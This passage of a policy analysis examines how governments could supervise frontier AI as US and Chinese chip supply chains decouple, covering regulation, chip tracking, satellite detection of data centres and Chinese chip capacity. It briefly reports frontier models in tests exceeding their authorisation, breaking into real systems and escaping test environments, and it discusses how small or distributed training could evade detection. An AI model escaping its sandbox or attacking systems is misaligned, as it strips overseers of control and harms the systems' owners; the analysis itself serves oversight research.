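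Content control still gives Chinese regulators something to build on. They know who the developers are, have staff who review models, and can delay a launch. If they began testing for dangerous capabilities, they could act on the results with their existing powers, but they would need better tests. Hu Naying, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *A Warning as AI Oversteps Its Bounds* (2026) that work is still needed on methods for supervising tests during research and development, assessing high-risk autonomous capabilities, and monitoring models after deployment. Those methods cover most of what a supervisor of frontier development would need. The admission is credible because the institute runs such tests itself, and in its experiments some frontier models exceeded their authorisation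 and attacked real systems.

There are other reasons for doubt. The policy that makes agent developers responsible for loss of control also sets a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, and officials who have to meet it may not want to delay products. The legal basis is also fairly weak. The rules on registration and security assessments are administrative regulations, and Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends turning them into higher-level legislation that would be easier to enforce. The government has made comprehensive AI legislation a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

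Foreigners also have trouble telling how strict the tests are, because Chinese regulators publish the names of registered services but not their test results. This is a good reason to be unsure about Chinese supervision, but it does not show that the supervision is bad.

The United States does worse than China on binding national rules. American companies, unlike Chinese ones, generally don't need permission to offer a new model to the public. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day of the September accord, President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, but that was the company's decision. Zhong's complaint on *Qiushi*'s website that the American approach pays too little attention to safety is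 partisan, but it is hard to dispute at the federal level.

Outsiders find out more about American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins themselves, California has a legal right to some incident reports, and CAISI has tested models before release. But much of this depends on the companies' goodwill.

The worry that China will supervise frontier development badly is therefore reasonable, but decoupling is not the main reason for it. Neither China nor the United States has strong public supervision of training and internal testing, and neither did when their developers bought the same chips. Decoupling would be more to blame if it made governments reluctant to regulate. Chiueh argues that Washington and Beijing both oppose tighter regulation because they worry about the future competitiveness of their AI industries. That seems right, but the two countries would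 still compete if they traded chips freely.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a Chinese lab registers its model and passes the tests in China, but tells the European Commission nothing about how it trained the model. If the lab offers the model in Europe, the Commission has jurisdiction and can demand documents. If the lab refuses, the Commission can fine it or order the model off the market, which may be enough to persuade a lab that wants European revenue to comply. If the lab serves only Chinese customers, the Commission has no jurisdiction and almost no leverage. The lab then escapes European supervision, though Chinese regulators still supervise it.

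Chinese export controls could make such a lab even harder for foreigners to examine. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of the weights (trained parameters) and source code of the country's most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on sensitive "important data", as well as models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Open-source technology would be exempt or get easier licences.

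ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies already have to register some transfers, such as sales and licences to foreigners, and that China's commerce ministry can extend the requirement to other kinds. If the ministry decided that showing a closed model to a European inspector was an export, the model's developer might be unable to satisfy Brussels without Beijing's permission. The same rules would give Beijing a better view of its own developers, even though Brussels could see less of them.

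A model that a company uses only for its own research can fall into gaps in supervision that do not depend on where its chips came from. If the company is American, federal testing is voluntary and aimed at models that are about to be released, which this one may never be. The September accord covers its training, but leaves the checking to the company and its auditor. California receives summaries of any risk assessments the company has made. The AI Act mostly applies to models on the market, and its preamble excludes those used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that helps to build the company's next product is essential to it. China's 2023 registration rules would not apply to a model that a Chinese company kept in-house.

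The last case is the testing that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers say that it does not apply to models still in testing. The exemption does not, however, cover testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not enforce the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

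Both readings have some merit. OpenAI meant the test to stay sealed, so it is odd to call the result real-world testing. But Hugging Face's servers were real whatever OpenAI intended, and the exemption fits the unreleased model in the test better than it fits OpenAI's existing flagship, which also took part. Officials may also be able to avoid the problem. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As of 4 December the Commission had only requested information from the two companies, though it planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

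Both companies briefed the Commission before they went public, so it had some information before it had settled the question of jurisdiction. The briefings were useful, but they came after the break-ins. Even on the Commission's own reading, it can act on a dangerous test only once the test environment has failed, and if the lawyers are right, it may not be able to act even then.

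## What governments can see with and without a shared chip supply chain

A Chinese lab that serves only Chinese customers can ignore a letter from the European Commission. To find out what the lab is training, or to make it stop, European officials would have to use something the lab needs from abroad, most likely its chips. This is the reasoning behind the first premise, that the supervision of frontier AI relies on a shared supply chain. One way to test the premise is to ask which kinds of oversight would still work if China made all its own chips.

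### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models:

- Detectability: frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- Excludability: a supplier can withhold a chip from a customer, which is much harder to do with a file.
- Quantifiability: companies can measure and report computing power, and others can check the reports.
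- Concentrated supply: a few companies dominate several steps of production, and supply is slow to respond to demand.

Governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to build it, and to enforce rules.

Most of the four properties do not depend on who designs the chips. A data centre full of Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, still needs power and cooling, and someone inside can count its chips as easily as Nvidia's. A separate Chinese supply chain could be just as concentrated, and Huawei could turn customers away just as Nvidia can. But concentrated supply helps the government that has authority over the suppliers, and in Huawei's case that is the Chinese government.

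The premise is therefore wrong about domestic supervision. It may still be right about foreign developers, since a government has no authority over them and has to learn about them through other companies.

### Watching a network and cutting people off from it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two ways a state can gain power from authority over a central hub in a network that other countries depend on. It can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), and it can cut others off (the chokepoint effect). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks about international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the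 US and the EU.

A government that cuts a country off from a network can lose the ability to watch that country through it. When Iranian payments no longer go through SWIFT, the US Treasury has no SWIFT messages about them to read. Other countries that fear being cut off also have a reason to build a network that Washington can't watch.

In 2025, the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and official exports paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia is a listed company that reports its revenue from China, and Epoch AI uses those figures to estimate how many of its chips went there. Epoch AI has much less information about Huawei. Its *Methodology* assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips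 to Chinese customers as a single group, because Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. When a Chinese company switches from Nvidia to Huawei, Nvidia's revenue figures no longer cover its purchases, which makes them harder to estimate.

Some buyers turned to smugglers instead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

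The comparison with SWIFT makes the loss of information look larger than it was. Banks send a message for every payment, whereas a chip passes through the supply chain once, and its sale record doesn't show what the buyer later trains on it. Beijing also wanted Huawei to replace Nvidia regardless of what Washington did. And a government might reasonably accept knowing a little less about a rival's chips if the rival ends up with fewer of them. Cloud computing is closer to SWIFT because the provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses the chips, so cutting off a cloud customer loses more information than cutting off a chip buyer.

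### Three jobs in enforcing a limit

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether anyone could enforce an agreement among several countries to limit AI development, using eight published proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. They divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

For chips in monitored facilities, the proposals include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check the declared results. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough. It also works fairly well if the limit has to be lowered, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, although costs rise as the rules cover more facilities.

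Tracking new chips requires following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The regime blocks transfers to anywhere else and halts production at any factory whose chips it can't track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few companies make advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines.

The remaining job is to find chips that are already in undeclared places. If tracking new chips works, this search is needed only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can leak out afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first of the three jobs to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. They call the size at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They also found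 that existing proposals focus on chips under monitoring more than on the other two jobs.

The shared supply chain matters most for tracking new chips. If outsiders can't track them, unrecorded chips will keep accumulating, and a one-off search for them would have to become permanent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges it considerably easier to track new production than to trace chips already sold, and expects tracking to become much harder if more factories make chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow.

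### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much compute might be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The totals also fit, since 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million, and Epoch AI says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total.

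For Chinese chips, the number of chips can differ widely from their computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia where one building, due in 2028, should hold about 76,000 of Huawei's next chips. Epoch AI expects the building to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half an H100 per chip.

Tracing chips to their owners takes a good deal of inference, even for American companies. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers, but it has said that its four or five largest account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking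 part of Meta's investment during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Researchers have traced most of the world's AI compute to an owner but only a small part of it to a building. In late 2025, the 13 large American data centres in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the 15 million delivered by then. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% to the later total of 20.2 million, though 2.5 million would be only 12% of that. The hub focused on the largest sites, so a broader search would find more.

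Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A supervisor who knew the owner of every chip would still need the cloud companies' records to find out who was training which models.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, including the part attributed to China, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents is a hundred times the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier training example, so public records of the shared supply chain still leave a large gap.

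The American government could narrow the gap much more easily than Epoch AI can, because it could require Nvidia to report its customers. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips in 2024, and such registries were still among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed in 2026. Governments therefore still lack much of the visibility that decoupling threatens, though they could arrange to have it.

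### What satellites can find

Satellites can observe a data centre without the host country's cooperation, whether its chips are Chinese or American. Epoch AI has images of the Horinger campus going back to October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. It judged that one building was running in June 2025, partly because coloured smears around the cooling fans in the image showed they were turning. By August 2026 it estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

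A second campus in Inner Mongolia is larger, at 221 megawatts and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both as "speculative", and it can only estimate which chips are inside. Outsiders can watch a Chinese data centre being built, building by building, without being sure who owns or uses its chips.

Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three sizes, and the main clue is the cooling equipment.

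A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It typically has an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and has no distinctive features visible in satellite images.

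Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Analysts would also have to distinguish the larger sites from smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which use a lot of power around the clock. Utilities hold these records, and a government that didn't want foreigners counting its chips would be unlikely to share them. It could also close its airspace to foreign aircraft, so they would not help much either.

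The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample included. They acknowledge that one study can show detection is possible at 10 megawatts without showing that it is impossible below that. The classifier's usefulness for searching a whole country would also depend on how many ordinary buildings it flagged by mistake.

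Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, rumours and existing databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites under 100 megawatts may escape notice and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. That limit is ten times Clymer's, and it applies to the United States, an unusually open country.

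Concealment lowers the chance of detecting a facility of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect one at the upper end of that range to be hard to hide.

A site's chips also affect how much computing power it can hold before it becomes visible from space. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses in Inner Mongolia get about 480 and 560 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment. That is roughly half of what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for H100s. A 10-megawatt site with such chips would supply only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. A bloc that relies on less efficient chips is therefore easier to watch from space, though it will become harder to watch as its chips improve.

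Better algorithms would also make it harder for governments to detect the training of advanced models, even if every chip in the world came from Nvidia. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, assuming the same training time. Those chips could fit in a site that satellites might miss.

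### What a second supply chain changes

Outsiders need Huawei's records to track its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the eight proposals, lists Huawei among the manufacturers whose sales records would reveal undeclared clusters. Each country's own authorities would collect the records and compare them with the clusters companies had declared. If Beijing refused to take part, outsiders would have to estimate Huawei's output.

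Without a shared chip supply chain, governments would probably still know where the factories were. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. But a factory's location doesn't reveal how many working chips it makes. That depends on how many wafers go in, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of the dies work, and every chipmaker guards that last number closely.

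The figures in this example are invented. A bloc makes one million AI chips in a year and does not share its production records. Outsiders estimate the number of wafers correctly but assume that 50% of the dies work, when the true share is closer to 56%. They therefore estimate about 900,000 chips, missing about 100,000, or 10% of the total. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, like those planned for Horinger, the missing chips equal about 50,000 H100s, which would be enough for five clusters as powerful as the one in the earlier training example.

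The missing 100,000 chips might be in a warehouse or in a campus that outsiders have already photographed, so an error in the count does not necessarily mean there is a hidden data centre. The figures would not show where the chips were. If the same error were repeated each year at the same output, 300,000 chips would be unaccounted for after three years.

A 10% error in estimating a country's compute would be a very good result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The true figure could be 36% below the central estimate or 71% above it. Some of that uncertainty comes from smuggled and rented chips, so the range overstates the uncertainty about domestic production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute made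 since 2022 has ended up in China, about twice the Chinese share in its ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips.

Official analysts have similar problems. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is opaque. It also leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

These gaps are no larger than the one in the shared supply chain, where 3.36 million H100-equivalents have no clearly identified owner in public data. But Washington can address that gap by demanding records from Nvidia, while it has no power to demand them from Huawei.

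Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a fallback, halting production at factories that nobody can track. They assume that countries have already agreed to the regime and put it into practice, and they analyse only its technical feasibility, leaving aside sovereignty and how the United States and China would check on each other. Those limits are reasonable for a technical paper, but a state that had built its own chip industry so that foreigners could not cut it off would be very unlikely to close its factories because foreigners couldn't count the chips. Outsiders might still slow production by withholding parts for imported machines, but not if the state's supply chain were fully independent.

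The premise is therefore strongest where outsiders need an accurate count of chips or a way to stop production. It is much weaker for the largest training sites, which are visible from space whoever made the chips. Satellite images often don't show who owns these sites or what they are used for.

### What intelligence agencies may know

All of these limits come from open research, but intelligence agencies may also have better images, informants and intercepted communications. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the smallest detectable site depends on what agencies can achieve by combining these methods, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

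Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of learning that a secret Chinese frontier programme existed, because it would need a lot of equipment, power and skilled staff, and someone in it might talk. They would find it harder to be confident that they had found everything. Some of their tools, such as sensors that pick up vibration or noise, have to be close to a suspected building, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

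A separate supply chain also makes the agencies' work harder. American officials can ask Nvidia about its customers, but they would have to spy on Huawei to learn about Huawei's. What they learned might stay secret to protect the source. A president or a general could still use it, but the European Commission can't fine a company based on a report it hasn't seen.

### Training across many small sites

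Size-based detection assumes that a frontier training run takes place in one or a few large facilities, because the chips in an ordinary run have to merge their corrections after every step.

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps. The sites then average their changes, update their copies and continue training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that connection speed no longer slows training if the sites keep computing while they exchange data and the interval between exchanges is long enough.

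A site needs much less bandwidth if it sends its changes less often. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, one full set of changes at 16 bits per parameter is 810 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, sending changes after every step requires roughly 81 gigabytes per second, while sending them after every 100 steps requires about 0.8 gigabytes per second. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which limits this saving.

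By 2026 successive improvements had further reduced the bandwidth needed, and research was continuing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) cites a method designed for slow networks between distant sites. It is less clear that many small sites could together train a frontier model. Barnett says only that further advances might allow catastrophically dangerous models to be trained across small clusters. Published practice may also understate what is possible. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large data centres as long as nobody restricts them, so the strongest reason to spread a large run over many sites would be a ban.

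If the method worked at that scale, satellites would become much less useful. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s have the same computing power as one cluster of 10,000, but each site draws about 1 megawatt and has the kind of cooling a hospital might use. An analyst who found one would see a small data centre, with no sign that it was part of a larger run.

Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. A government could try these at home, but it could not expect much help from internet providers in a rival bloc.

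Chip records would remain useful if training were spread across many buildings, because they would still show how many chips were missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point about records that follow each chip from owner to owner, and about whistleblower programmes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, partly to stop developers from combining many small ones. Satellites are reliable only for clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more, so such a rule would depend on records and people. Progress in distributed training therefore makes a separate supply chain more of a problem for outsiders, because they would have to rely on satellites if they lost the records, and distributed training makes satellites less effective.

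Even a shared supply chain would help governments little if AI models could be trained well across thousands of ordinary consumer devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this would defeat checks built around specialised AI chips, and the companies that sell those chips would have no record of the devices used.

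## Whether a separate Chinese supply chain can support frontier AI

The second premise (that decoupling creates pipelines independent of the shared supply chain) and the fifth (that those pipelines' products are capable enough to matter) both depend on what Chinese industry can make. If there are few Huawei chips and nobody can train a good model on them, an outsider who can't count the chips has less to worry about.

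Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides layer by layer in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group. They judged in August that the G7 countries and their partners dominated semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, that China led in energy, and that the two sides had reached parity in AI models. China could match its rivals' models despite its much worse chips partly because Chinese developers have mostly trained on foreign chips.

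### Equipment and fabrication

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It uses an older technology, deep ultraviolet lithography, and exposes the same layer several times to draw fine patterns, which is slower and leaves more defects. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

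Chinese toolmakers are trying to remove this limit. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its machines have helped make more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Those are "dry" machines, which are less advanced than the immersion machines needed for 7-nanometre chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* notes that no factory has deployed the immersion machine the company announced in 2023. *Intelligence Portal*, an anonymous online tracker, relays a December 2025 Reuters report of a Chinese EUV prototype in Shenzhen, with the first working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. If those chips arrive in 2028, Epoch AI's forecast will look too pessimistic, but ASML took about five years to go from a prototype to volume production.

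Many of the chips SMIC makes don't work. The Center for a New American Security estimates, as quoted by Heffernan, that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that low yields would make SMIC's newest process unviable for large AI chips. Huawei uses the process for large AI chips anyway, but has made the dies smaller. Its 2025 chip had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 each.

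The benefit follows from a standard formula. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² smartphone die with a yield of 70%, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that density, 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. The smaller die nearly doubles the share of each wafer that SMIC can sell, but Huawei gets less circuitry in each chip.

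Capacity is also short. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 designers competing for the same production lines. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe industry-wide shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028.

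### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on such memory took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The main Chinese replacement comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in October CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. Around 70% of SK Hynix's chips work.

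Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It divides them by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore contain foreign memory. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei had not said who supplied the HBM it was shipping.

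### How much computing power this adds up to

Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. Taking the high end of Epoch's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the share to only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives nearly the same central figure for 2026 and expects it to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

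Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, which would bring the national total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Only a small part of that comes from chips made with Chinese HBM. At half an H100 each, 240,000 of these chips supply about 120,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than xAI had in one cluster in July 2024.

That is small next to American production, but not in absolute terms. If one developer ran all 120,000 for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the training run would use about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at half that utilisation, which may be more realistic for Chinese hardware, the run would exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

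Epoch AI expects the binding limit to change by 2028. It uses industry forecasts in which CXMT raises the wafers it allocates to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73 times to 11, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, it would produce 12 to 18 million, still well below what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

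Huawei now plans to have the Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than in the roadmap behind those forecasts, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum*. Having the chip ready sooner will not add much to total output if Huawei lacks the memory to go with it.

### Using the chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, but data crossing Huawei's larger system passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei's system therefore works well only if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. It also uses more electricity, which China has plenty of.

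Huawei's software is weaker than its chips. CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is years less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Chinese chips have done much better at inference. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one Nvidia B300 does the inference work of three to five Ascends. On paper, the B300 is nearly seven times faster than a 950DT at arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters more for inference than for most training because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory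 repeatedly as it generates an answer. Chinese chips are therefore closer to being an adequate substitute for running models than for training them.

DeepSeek's R2 failure may not be a good guide to 2027. Epoch AI points out that Chinese labs now have a strong incentive to find and fix CANN's faults, and that each large job they run on it gives Huawei information for improving both the software and the next chip.

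### Which models use Chinese chips

Alibaba has made the boldest statement about training. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company was already training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* and the Chinese technology site ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) both report this.

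It isn't clear which model Wu meant. Alibaba (2026) had announced in September that Qwen 4 was in training and that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would follow. But Qwen4-Max went on sale three days before the call, so "next generation" probably refers to one of its successors. Wu also did not say whether T-Head chips were doing all of the training, including the long first run that takes the most compute. Nine days before the call, Alibaba had announced plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gave it a reason to present the chips favorably. It had also planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad in 2027. Alibaba probably does some real training on its own chips but would still prefer Nvidia's.

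DeepSeek, which used Nvidia H800s for V3 and R1, is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. This is weaker evidence than Wu's statement because it doesn't come from DeepSeek.

Delays at other labs have also revealed their dependence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, may slip into 2027 because of the new American limits on renting chips abroad. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Tencent's president has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

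The second premise is therefore true for running models but only starting to become true for training them. A Chinese developer can already serve users on a mostly Chinese system. Training a flagship model from start to finish on Chinese logic dies with Chinese memory would be a much stronger test, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has documented doing so.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Analysts measure this lag by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI comparison of this kind, which put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months.

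A gap in benchmark points is a weaker measure of how far Chinese models trail in time. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The firm recently added tests that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, which explains part of the recent widening. Measures in time and in points both cover only released models, so they understate the gap if American labs wait longer than Chinese labs before releasing their models.

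Chinese labs owe much of their position to following American labs closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American labs. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that American labs have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. With a completely separate pipeline, they would lose much of this help along with the chips. The lag that matters for the fifth premise is therefore probably closer to a year than to six months.

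### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how American policy could change the balance by 2030. It measures the balance as the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two endings, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

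| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through US cloud firms | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

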